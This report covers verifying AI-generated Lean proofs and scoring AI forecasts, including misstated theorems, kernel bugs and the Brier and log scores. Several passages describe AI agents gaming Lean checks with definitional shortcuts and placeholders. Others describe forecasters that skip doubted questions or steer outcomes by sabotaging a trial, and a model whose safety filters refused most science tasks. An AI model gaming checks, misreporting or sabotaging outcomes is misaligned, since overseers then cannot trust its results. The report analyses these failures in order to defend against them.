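OpenAI's October release shows why reviewers need to check that Lean code states the same theorem as the paper, even when the code is sound. The release originally contained 722 papers. OpenAI has since retracted three, none of which came with Lean code, because of a sign error, leaving the 719 that Eigner and colleagues counted. Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the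 main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise and described the files as code that went with the papers, so it was readers who mistook "comes with Lean code" for "verified".

Another AI system might be able to compare some of the statements. Mickus and Petkevičius report results from LeanTrail, a tool that matches papers with their formal versions. In 17.9% of the cases where Gemini 3.8 Flash judged that Lean code covered a result, the formal statement was in fact weaker. GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake, but it recognised only 52.4% of the results that the code did cover. A pipeline could use a cautious model like GPT-6 Sol to pass some statements and send the rest to a person, who need not be a Lean expert. In *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), a mathematician who describes himself as probably the worst student in his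 Lean course says that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check that his own papers were formalised correctly.

Compiling the code can be a practical obstacle. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Fermat proof, he isolated the code in a sandbox because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. He then ran out of memory, and told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for the proof until he saw it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled.

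Code can compile in a proof assistant without proving the claimed statement. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks from one group of AI agents because the agents had used a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof. In another study, auditors rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because the proofs relied on a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. For this reason, *The Lean Language Reference* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones, whatever the AI system's intentions.

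The reference recommends a program called comparator for these cases. Someone other than the prover writes a "challenge" file with the agreed statement and its proof left blank. The AI system supplies a separate file with the proof. Comparator then checks that the statements in the two files are identical and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. The AI system can't quietly redefine a term, because the definitions in the challenge file are the ones that count.

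Even accurate counts of proved theorems can mislead. Mickus and Petkevičius audited a public campaign to find a faster way of multiplying large whole numbers. The platform marked 87.9% of its 289 entries as proved, along with five of its ten main goals. Three of those five were proved in full, and the other two only for particular constants. In a separate session, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 21 theorems that Lean accepted, but none was part of the proof of the target.

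The Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis passed all four of Buzzard's tests, but that proof had an advantage because its statement was already in Mathlib. Buzzard wrote that for many of OpenAI's October papers, nobody had yet run all the tests, though he had no reason to expect any to fail. A pipeline should leave those results unresolved until someone has run all four tests.

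### What a formal proof shows about the written one

An AI-generated result often comes as a written paper and a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows why the Lean proof can fail as a check on the paper even when both reach the same conclusion.

In one test, ChatGPT was given a correct theorem with a wrong proof and asked for a Lean version of the argument. The theorem says that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The written proof factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and says that both factors are non-negative. The factorisation is wrong, because at *x* = 0 the original expression equals 1 but the product equals −1. The claim about the factors is also wrong, because *x* − 1 is negative whenever *x* is below 1. ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* +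 1). Lean accepted it, and anyone who took that as confirmation of the written proof would have been misled.

Their main example, which is more consequential, is a proof that OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026. It showed that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when a suitable outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI released a paper and a Lean formalisation together.

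One lemma in the paper takes a smooth function *F* on a two-dimensional surface and solves an equation for another function, φ. It bounds φ and its first *m* derivatives using the size of *F* and its first *m* + 4 derivatives. The corresponding Lean theorem is weaker because it requires control over the first *m* + 5 derivatives of *F* to reach the same conclusion.

The difference comes from the proofs, which both split *F* into waves of different frequencies *k*. Solving the equation can magnify each wave by a factor of about |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives multiplies it by up to |*k*|<sup>*m*</sup>. If *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* are controlled, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|*k*|<sup>*m*+4</sup>. Multiplying these factors gives 1/|*k*|³, which has a finite sum over all frequencies in two dimensions. The Lean proof instead uses 1/|*k*|⁴, which requires controlling one more derivative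 of *F*.

The paper's reasoning therefore seems to work at this step if the earlier bound it uses is correct, but Lean hasn't checked that reasoning. Bastounis and colleagues found a second mismatch in an estimate for pressure. The formal bound contains a quantity that the written one lacks, and it comes from a substantially different argument. They say they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct.

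These mismatches undermine the use of Lean as evidence for the written argument, but not the formal theorem. The kernel checked that the lemmas in the Lean proof are strong enough for its conclusion, so the theorem doesn't depend on the paper's stronger ones. The Lean proof is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the formal theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative lemma needs to check it separately.

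Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve all the ambiguities in mathematical prose, and that the problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This result covers all possible texts, so it rules out a perfect general translator. It does not estimate how often an AI system will misstate a theorem such as M, and a person can still check a particular translation.

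Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, reviewed 18 assessments of the written proofs of ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August, before the October release. All ten results had Lean formalisations. No confirmed error in a main result remained after the audit, but some assessments examined only part of the argument, and three results had only one assessment.

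The strongest reservation concerns the eighth result, which is about the volume of certain geometric shapes. One reviewer asked for major revisions because the written proof skipped too many steps to be fully checked independently. The reviewer had not found an error, so Sienicki and Sienicki classify the verification as incomplete. In this report's terms, the written proof is unresolved, even though a formal proof of the main result exists.

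Reviewers also made a mistake. One early assessment reported an apparent error in the sixth result, on quantum games, because software that extracted the text from a PDF had dropped a bar above a symbol. This turned the probability of losing into the probability of winning. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula but didn't apply to the one in the paper, so the reviewers withdrew it.

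The audit is useful evidence that the ten written proofs contain no obvious errors. It isn't fully independent evidence about human checking, because under the audit's rules an AI-led analysis counts as human-accountable if a person has checked and adopted it. It also provides little evidence about the 722 papers that came two months later.

### When the kernel is wrong

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a claimed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive integer and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, but it was invalid and relied on a bug in Lean's kernel.

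Lean's kernel did not check part of a certain kind of definition, so a specially constructed file could make it accept any statement, including a false one. Kiran Gopinathan reported the bug on 28 July. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour and released it in *Lean 4.32.2* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026). According to de Moura, the bug was a programming mistake, not a flaw in the logic Lean is based on.

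Lean guards against such mistakes by checking the same proof with another kernel. But nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language, had also accepted the disproof. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), a computer scientist who has worked on proof assistants for decades, says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a false proof that a kernel had accepted.

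De Moura's account is more favourable to independent checkers. Kumar had used a week-old version of nanoda with an unrelated bug that its developers had already fixed, and the up-to-date version had neither bug. A specialised AI system from OpenAI then searched Lean's kernel and found several more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. People went looking for these bugs, so they don't quite answer Paulson's point about false proofs in practice, but they show that a second kernel can catch what the first one misses.

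A second checker helps less if it shares part of its design with the first. The checker lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the kernel's design. This is a common-cause error, a fault that makes several checks wrong together, so even ten checkers derived from the same design could all accept the same false proof.

Lean's developers have since added checkers with stronger guarantees. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote under close human supervision. It comes with a formal proof that its checking procedure is consistent if standard set theory is. A second version, con-ron, follows the same procedure in another programming language, so a compiler bug is unlikely to affect both. A single command now checks a project with the official kernel and four others.

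Using con-leche still requires some trust in the official kernel, which checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. This makes the arrangement partly circular, though a kernel bug would matter only if that proof happened to depend on it. De Moura says the present method also won't scale to the largest projects now under way, one of which already exceeds 50 million lines.

Proof checking also needs an "unresolved" verdict. When Sutherland ran the released versions of con-leche and con-ron on the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, neither gave a verdict, because the proof used a kind of definition they didn't support. A newer version of con-leche accepted the proof. A pipeline that recorded every result other than "accepted" as "rejected" would have recorded this correct proof as rejected twice.

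### Is a machine-checked proof enough?

In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process of reading, doubting, simplifying, teaching and using it. They argued that machine verifications can't earn the same trust because they are too long and dull for anyone to treat this way. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply the argument to OpenAI's October release, which they call industrial pollution.

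Mathematical claims depend on definitions. In 1750, Euler stated that *V* − *E* + *F* = 2 for a solid with flat faces, where *V*, *E* and *F* are its numbers of corners, edges and faces. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians took about a century to find a definition that ruled out such cases. A Lean proof based on the wrong definition would be valid but would not establish the intended claim.

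This is a good argument for checking statements carefully, and Buzzard also puts that check first. DeMillo and Lipton predict that for truly interesting theorems, the definitions will never settle and formal provers will always report failure. Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann Hypothesis are counterexamples to the prediction about definitions, because both are interesting and mathematicians agree on their statements.

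DeMillo and Lipton also ask who checks the checker. They point out that one false result in a shared library could let someone prove anything, and they treat the Collatz episode as evidence that checkers share blind spots. De Moura's account of two unrelated bugs contradicts that reading, although lean4lean is a fair example of a shared blind spot. DeMillo and Lipton are wrong that a user must trust the language model that wrote the proof. The kernel checks the finished proof in the same way whoever wrote it, just as anyone can check the factors of RSA-896 by multiplying them, without trusting Claude.

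Hales argues for formal proof because it checks every step down to the foundations, and what he values most in mathematics is its consistency and its reliability for science and civilisation. He also addresses the worry that Lean's logic might be unsound. Benjamin Werner showed in 1997 that standard set theory can be translated into a type theory like Lean's, and that a version of that type theory can be translated back into set theory with some additional axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore imply one in the extended set theory, which mathematicians have studied for decades.

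Hales has the better argument on reliability. A formal proof with a carefully checked statement, tested by several kernels, is much less likely to contain an error than a long proof that a few referees have read. Referees will find an error late in a manuscript only if they read that far. Kernels also have bugs, but triggering the known ones required specially constructed files, and developers can fix each bug once for all users.

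DeMillo and Lipton's last objection is that an unreadable proof is useless even if it is correct. People can use the techniques in a good proof elsewhere, but from a verified proof that no one understands, they learn only that the claim is true. This is a serious objection to publishing hundreds of papers and calling the problems solved. It matters less to the operators, who want to know whether the bound holds.

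But understanding the proof is useful even to them. Someone who has followed the proof of M knows that it relies on identical machines, so they will ask what happens when the data centre buys some faster ones, which someone who knows only that the proof passed Lean's check might not think to do.

Fukui proposes a division of labour in which the kernel checks whether the proof is valid, while people choose the right statement beforehand and work out why the theorem is true afterwards. Fukui, a psychiatrist rather than a professional mathematician, also describes a failed proof of his own. He had submitted a paper on whether a three-by-three magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. The reviewer declined to search for an error and suggested formalising it in Lean. When Fukui did so, with AI doing most of the coding, he had to state one step separately and discovered that he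 had never proved it. This did not show that his theorem was false.

### Checking M

Ronald Graham's 1966 version of the earlier proof of M gives a slightly stronger bound. As before, *T* is the shortest possible total running time on *m* identical machines, and the program's last job to finish starts at time *s* and runs for time *p*. The earlier proof counted only the *m* × *s* of work done before *s*. Graham also counts the last job, so the total work is at least *ms* + *p*. No schedule can complete more than *mT* of work by time *T*, which gives

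*ms* + *p* ≤ *mT*, so *s* ≤ *T* − *p*/*m*.

The program finishes at *s* + *p*, which is at most *T* + *p*(1 − 1/*m*). Since *p* is at most *T*, the total is at most (2 − 1/*m*)*T*.

This bound is the best possible for the scheduler's rule. Suppose there are two machines and jobs of one, one and two hours, in that order. The scheduler gives each machine a one-hour job and then starts the two-hour job, so it finishes after three hours. Putting both one-hour jobs on one machine and the two-hour job on the other would take two hours. The ratio is 3/2, which equals the bound of 2 − 1/2 for two machines. The factor of 2 in M is weaker, so M follows from Graham's bound.

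To state M in Lean, someone must first define job lists, plans and finishing times. Suppose that a plan assigns each job to a machine, `finish p a` is the time in whole seconds at which plan `a` completes job list `p`, and `greedy p` is the plan that the scheduler's rule produces. The statement could then be:

```lean
theorem M (p : Jobs) (a : Plan) (T : ℕ)
    (h : finish p a ≤ T) :
    finish p (greedy p) ≤ 2 * T
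```

In words, for every job list, every plan and every time *T*, if the plan finishes by *T*, the scheduler finishes by 2*T*. This includes the best plan, so it gives the intended bound.

Now suppose that the report had put it this way: "If any plan finishes by time *T*, the scheduler finishes by 2*T*." The word "any" could mean "at least one" or "every". An AI system that chose the wrong meaning might write:

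```lean
theorem M_misstated (p : Jobs) (T : ℕ)
    (h : ∀ a : Plan, finish p a ≤ T) :
    finish p (greedy p) ≤ 2 * T := by
  have := h (greedy p)
  omega
```

The symbol ∀ means "for every". This version assumes that every plan finishes by *T*, including the worst one. The scheduler's plan is one of them, so it finishes by *T* and therefore by 2*T*. The last two lines are the whole proof, and a proof assistant would accept them. With the three jobs above, the worst plan puts everything on one machine and takes four hours. The misstated theorem therefore guarantees only an eight-hour limit for the scheduler, whereas the correct one guarantees four.

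The code compiles, uses no extra axioms and doesn't exploit a bug, so every kernel would accept the proof. To find the problem, someone would have to compare the theorem with the original claim.

One way to find such mistakes is to test the theorem on a scheduler that should fail it. Suppose a bad scheduler puts every job on the same machine. With 400 machines and 400 one-hour jobs, it takes 400 hours when one hour is possible. The proof of `M_misstated` also works for this scheduler, so the statement must be too weak. The correct version can't be proved for this scheduler, because the scheduler is a counterexample.

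The operators also need to read the definitions. If each job has only one running time, whichever machine it runs on, the definition of `finish` assumes that all machines are identical, even though this assumption isn't stated in the theorem. The definition of a plan could also be too narrow. If the data centre can pause a job and finish it on another machine, the shortest possible schedule might involve doing so, but a definition that assigns each job to one machine excludes such schedules. Graham's argument also applies to them, so the AI system should be able to prove the bound with a broader definition.

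If the operators approve these definitions and the proof passes the other three tests, they can accept M as a claim about the scheduling rule. The proof does not show that the program running in the data centre follows that rule. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) traces this distinction to the philosopher James Fetzer, who argued in 1988 that formal verification establishes relations among formal objects, not how a physical machine behaves.

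## Scoring predictions of experiments and events

The operators can settle M without running the scheduler, but they have to wait for next month's trial to check P, the 80% forecast that waiting time will fall by at least 10%. One trial can't show whether 80% was a good estimate, so they also need a way to score many forecasts together.

### Fixing the question in advance

To score a prediction, someone writes down the event, its deadline, the forecaster's probability and the resolution criteria, which are the rules for deciding whether the event happened, before the outcome is known. After the deadline, someone applies the criteria and calculates the score.

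*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of careful criteria for resolving a question, in this case whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire before 1 March 2026. Only a written agreement signed by authorised representatives of both governments counted, so the question would resolve as "no" if there were only an informal understanding or a one-sided pause in the fighting.

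For P, the operators could record the following:

- **Event:** mean waiting time in the trial is at least 10% lower than in the month before it, under the old program.
- **Resolution criteria:** the operations team calculates both means from the data centre's own queue log. A cancelled job counts up to the moment of cancellation. If the trial runs for fewer than 20 days, the team annuls the question.
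- **Date:** the last day of next month.
- **Probability:** 80%, entered today.

The rule about cancelled jobs could determine the result, because without it, a scheduler that kept long jobs waiting until their owners cancelled them would look faster than it was.

### Why an honest probability gets the best score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

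Suppose that the forecaster believes the probability is *q* but may report any *p*. It expects to score (1 − *p*)² with probability *q* and *p*² with probability 1 − *q*, so its expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The report affects only the first term, which is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise. A forecaster who believes 80% therefore expects a score of 0.16 for reporting 80% and 0.1825 for exaggerating to 95%. A scoring rule is called proper if, as here, forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe.

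Some intuitive scoring rules are not proper. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome. A forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely and reports *p* expects to lose 0.8(1 − *p*) + 0.2*p*, or 0.8 − 0.6*p*. This is smallest at *p* = 1, so the forecaster should claim to be certain. Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, is no better, because it scores 51% and 99% the same.

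The log score is also proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is never above zero, and higher is better. An 80% forecast scores −0.22 if right and −1.61 if wrong. The log score differs from the Brier score mainly in how sharply the penalty for a mistake grows as confidence nears 100%. If an event doesn't happen, forecasts of 99% and 99.9% get almost the same Brier scores, 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. Operators who mainly fear confident mistakes may prefer the log score.

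### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose that events the AI system forecasts at 80% happen 60% of the time. After ten such forecasts, the operators would expect 8 hits and typically see 6. An accurate forecaster's hits would also vary, with a standard deviation of √(10 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 1.26, so the shortfall of 2 is only 1.6 standard deviations. An accurate forecaster would get 6 or fewer hits about 12% of the time. After 50 forecasts, the operators would expect 40 hits and typically see 30. That shortfall is 3.5 standard deviations, and an accurate forecaster would fall that far short in about one in a thousand sets of 50 forecasts.

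Smaller errors take more forecasts to detect. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of telling a well-calibrated 70% forecast from a poor 60% one. By the same arithmetic, if events forecast at 70% happen 60% of the time, the shortfall reaches two standard deviations after about 84 forecasts.

At one trial a month, 50 forecasts would take more than four years. The operators could collect them faster by asking for one forecast for each of 50 queues in a single trial. But these calculations assume that the outcomes are independent, and a power cut or an unusually busy month would affect all 50 queues.

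A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Calibration is useful, but it doesn't make forecasts informative. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but tells us nothing about who will win. Suppose a second forecaster gives five front-runners 10% each and everyone else 0.5%, and one of the five wins. This forecaster is less well calibrated, since one in five front-runners won instead of one in ten, but the forecast is more useful. The second forecaster also has the better average Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better. The operators should therefore look at calibration alongside a proper score.

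### Outcomes as a training reward

A developer can also use a proper scoring rule to train a forecasting model. The reward then depends on what happened, so the model gains nothing from an argument that merely sounds convincing. Turtel and colleagues tested whether the choice of proper rule matters.

The researchers collected 8,041 yes-or-no questions from news events, trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 of them and kept 965 for testing. For each training question, the model saw only news from before a cutoff date and produced eight forecasts. Training then reinforced the forecasts that scored above the average of the eight. The researchers ran this training with each of five scoring rules: the Brier score, the log score, the spherical score (another smooth proper rule) and two "beta" scores, which penalise errors more heavily in a chosen range of probabilities. Beta(2,8) emphasises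 low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) those near 50%.

| Reward in training | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies across ten bands of forecasts. The ranking score is the chance that an event that happened received a higher probability than one that didn't.

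Training improved the model under all five rewards. Always forecasting 28.5%, the share of test events that happened, would have scored 0.204. Training roughly doubled the original model's lead over that constant forecast.

All proper rules reward the same honest report in theory, but training is finite, and the rules differ in how much they reward an improvement in a given range. Under Beta(8,8), moving a forecast from 15% to 5% barely changes the score, so a model learns little about unlikely events. This may be why the model trained with Beta(8,8) improved least in calibration. Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to divide the errors into bias, missing information and random noise. The Brier reward mainly helped the model use more information, while the log reward made its forecasts less noisy. They found the same difference when they repeated those two conditions with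 three random seeds, but the small differences in overall score depended on the seed. They tested only one base model and ran the other three conditions once each.

Which type of error matters more depends on how operators use the forecasts. Operators who act on each forecast alone would want low noise. If they average several forecasts, much of the noise cancels out, and they would do better with the model that uses more information.

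### How well AI systems predict experiments

Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, tested predictions of 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. All came from studies published after March 2025, and the researchers switched off web search so that models couldn't look up the results. They tested 15 models:

- **OpenAI:** o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-5.2
- **Anthropic:** Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5
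- **Google:** Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Flash and 3 Pro
- **Others:** Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 32B and 235B, and DeepSeek v3

The models predicted between 14% and 26% of the outcomes correctly. Human experts, working on questions in their own subfields, managed about 20%.

The experts were better than the models at judging which outcomes they could predict. Both groups rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. Since the experts averaged only 20%, they can have given the top rating to at most about a fifth of the questions, so much of their skill was in recognising which outcomes they couldn't predict.

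The models did better on questions that the experts considered feasible to predict. This suggests that a pipeline could add an easy safeguard by asking a person whether anyone could predict a result before relying on a model's forecast of it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since then. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, October 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on biology experiments. Each question stated a hypothesis, such as that a drug makes a certain gene less active in one type of cancer cell. The model saw up to 16 results from related experiments and gave a probability that the hypothesis was true. Half of the hypotheses were true.

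Claude Opus 5 gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so about 74% of the time. But neither model's Brier score was significantly better than 0.25, which anyone could get by always answering 50%. The models' probabilities were too low overall, and new evidence changed them by more than the outcomes justified.

Igoe and colleagues then trained a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with proper scoring rules. The best version reached a Brier score of 0.177 and ranked hypotheses correctly 82% of the time. So training can fix poor calibration, at least with thousands of resolved cases. When they trained on two areas of biology and tested on a third, the calibration carried over but the ability to rank hypotheses largely didn't. The calibration may have carried over only because half the hypotheses were true in every area.

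The newest laboratory results come from *Science Prediction Universe*, in which Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents up to eight hours, a GPU and web access to rank experiments by their results. One task was to rank 13 versions of a chemical reaction by how much product each yields. A random ranking scores 0 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average on the 100 public tasks, at 0.478. Because published answers might leak, the researchers added 16 tasks from unpublished experiments, and 12 of the 13 agent set-ups beat chance on those too.

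The agents' rankings agreed with one another (0.52) more than with the measurements (0.33). Their errors have a common cause, so similar answers from five models to the same question give an operator much less evidence than five independent forecasts would.

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) studied predictions quite similar to P, which is about a software change, in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* Three models proposed and implemented 288 changes to machine-learning programs, and five models predicted how each change would affect the program's score. The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes. It was weaker at predicting the size of the effect, explaining about half of the variation, and all five models underestimated large effects. P is the harder kind of prediction because it requires waiting time to fall by at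 least 10%, not merely to fall. The models weren't noticeably more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models' ideas, which is somewhat reassuring when the system that wrote the scheduler also forecasts its performance.

AI systems now forecast public events, such as elections and economic data, about as well as the best people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. A year earlier the gap was about 20 points. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* drew a similar conclusion about superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) from the institute's own benchmark.

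### How a good score can mislead

Brier scores, where lower is better, depend heavily on which questions are asked. Paleka and colleagues describe a test with 50 questions that are as uncertain as coin flips and 50 about rare events that happen 5% of the time. Someone who knows only these base rates averages 0.25 on the first group and 0.0475 on the second. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the coin flips scores 0.125 overall. Another, who knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves to 0.15 on the coin flips, scores about 0.099 and ranks higher. If the rare events are outages that shut down a data centre, the operators would much prefer the first forecaster.

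The simplest remedy is to compare forecasters on the same questions. This isn't possible for ForecastBench's main comparison, because its superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and have no questions in common with the latest models. ForecastBench instead adjusts the scores for difficulty, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters object that each adjustment adds uncertainty, and that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in how the comparison turns out, but both points are sound. The institute also warns that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age.

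Bosse and colleagues built a system in which AI agents write forecasting questions and later resolve them. An expert carefully checked 100 of its 1,499 resolutions and found two wrong answers and two questions that should have been annulled. The researchers estimate an error rate of about 4.9%. They also estimate that about 3.9% of the questions needed annulling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions. A resolver that never annuls questions will record an answer even when the data doesn't exist. The Gemini 3 Pro agents that did most of the resolving would not have annulled any, partly because they accepted search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed that source.

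Such mistakes also change what a scoring rule rewards. Suppose the resolver gives the wrong answer 2% of the time, and the forecaster is certain that an event will happen. The forecaster should then report 98%, the probability that the resolver will record a "yes". A proper scoring rule rewards accurate forecasts of the recorded outcome, so a model trained on those outcomes will learn any predictable bias in how they are recorded. For P, the record can be no more accurate than the clocks and logs it is based on.

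**Leaked answers.** To avoid waiting, researchers often test models on events that have already happened and try to hide the results. Paleka and colleagues show that this is hard to do. A model that knows it is taking such a test in 2025 can deduce the answer to the 2021 question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could only have been settled by 2025 if the answer was "no". In one published dataset, the answers to at least 10% of questions could be deduced this way.

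Search engines can also reveal outcomes, even when results are restricted to dates before the event. When the researchers searched for Nihon Hidankyo, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and restricted the dates to the months before the award, a page celebrating the prize still appeared. P avoids this problem as long as the AI system commits to its probability before the trial starts, but a test of the same system on old trials does not, because the system may have read the reports.

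**Choosing the questions.** A forecaster can raise its average score by skipping hard questions, even unintentionally. Claude Opus 5.5's leading score of 0.478 in Tu and colleagues' test covers only 44 of the 100 public tasks, because safety filters made it refuse most tasks in biology, medicine and chemistry. If the researchers had counted every missing answer as the worst possible ranking, its average would have been −0.329. They instead adjusted for the difficulty of the tasks each model completed, and found no clear sign that the tasks Claude refused were harder for other models. For another model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the missing tasks did differ from the rest.

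An AI system that writes its own reports can leave out any prediction it doubts. The operators should therefore choose the questions themselves and score a missing answer as if the system had forecast the base rate.

Forecasters can also gamble to win a ranking. Paleka and colleagues give the example of someone forecasting 2025 American politics before the 2024 presidential election. An honest forecaster would average over both possible winners. One who assumes a particular winner will do terribly half the time, but will probably beat every honest competitor the other half. Operators who test many AI systems and keep the one with the best score may well be choosing a lucky gambler. A second test in a different period would help to expose it.

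Forecasters can sometimes influence the outcomes they predict. For example, some people post questions on forecasting sites about whether they will go to the gym that day. In P's case, the AI system has similar control if it makes the forecast and also runs the scheduler.

The argument for proper scoring assumes that the event's probability, *q*, is fixed, but a system that can influence the trial can change *q*. An honest forecaster expects a Brier score of *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.16 at 80% but zero, the best possible score, if the event is certain or impossible. The system can therefore improve its score by making the result more predictable. It could do this equally well by making the scheduler work better, which everyone wants, by slowing down the old program during the comparison month, or by forecasting 0% and making sure that the trial fails.

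Bansal and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 implement each other's ideas on three tasks, and 58 of 66 ideas gave nearly the same result whichever model implemented them. That suggests the implementer usually matters little, but neither model had anything to gain from a particular result. The operators can take the simple precaution of having a different team install the scheduler, run the trial and calculate the result.

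### What to do while waiting

Some checks on a forecast can be done before the outcome is known. The fastest is to test whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with one another. Suppose that, in separate sessions, the AI system gives an 80% chance that waiting time will fall by at least 10% and a 75% chance that it will fall by at least 5%. They can't both be right, because any fall of at least 10% is also a fall of at least 5%. A gambler could exploit the mistake by paying 75p for a bet that pays £1 if the fall is at least 5%, and selling for 80p a bet that pays £1 if the fall is at least 10%. The gambler keeps 5p whatever happens, and gains another £1 if the fall is at least 5% but less than 10%. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book.

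Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues turned this idea into ten tests in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). One checks whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Another checks whether the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, equals the probability of both. They measured each violation by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent forecasts, then compared these measurements with the models' Brier scores on questions with known answers. The correlation was above 0.9 for some tests, including those on conditional probabilities, but weak for others.

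Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found much the same with newer models. They asked 15 models 14 related questions about a stock's next-day return, then calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against each model's answers. The models' ranking by consistency closely matched their ranking by Brier score (correlation 0.91). But the guaranteed profits varied by a factor of about 100, while the Brier scores were all between 0.197 and 0.216, so large differences in consistency corresponded to small differences in accuracy.

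A consistent forecaster can be completely wrong. Andrews and Sarkar point out that someone who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% never contradicts themselves. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to make them consistent, its forecasts became no more accurate. So if the AI system fails these tests, the operators have good reason to distrust its 80% forecast, but passing them is only weak evidence for that forecast. The tests would also lose much of their value if developers trained models to pass them.

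A short-term proxy, an early measurement that stands in for the final one, can provide evidence about the trial itself. The choice of proxy matters. Tu and colleagues read through their agents' work and found that in unsuccessful runs the agents had typically calculated something convenient that didn't determine the result. At the data centre, mean waiting time in the trial's first week is a much better proxy than the more tempting measure of how busy the machines are, because machines can be busy while jobs wait for hours. Even so, the first week's mean could miss a rush at the end of the month.

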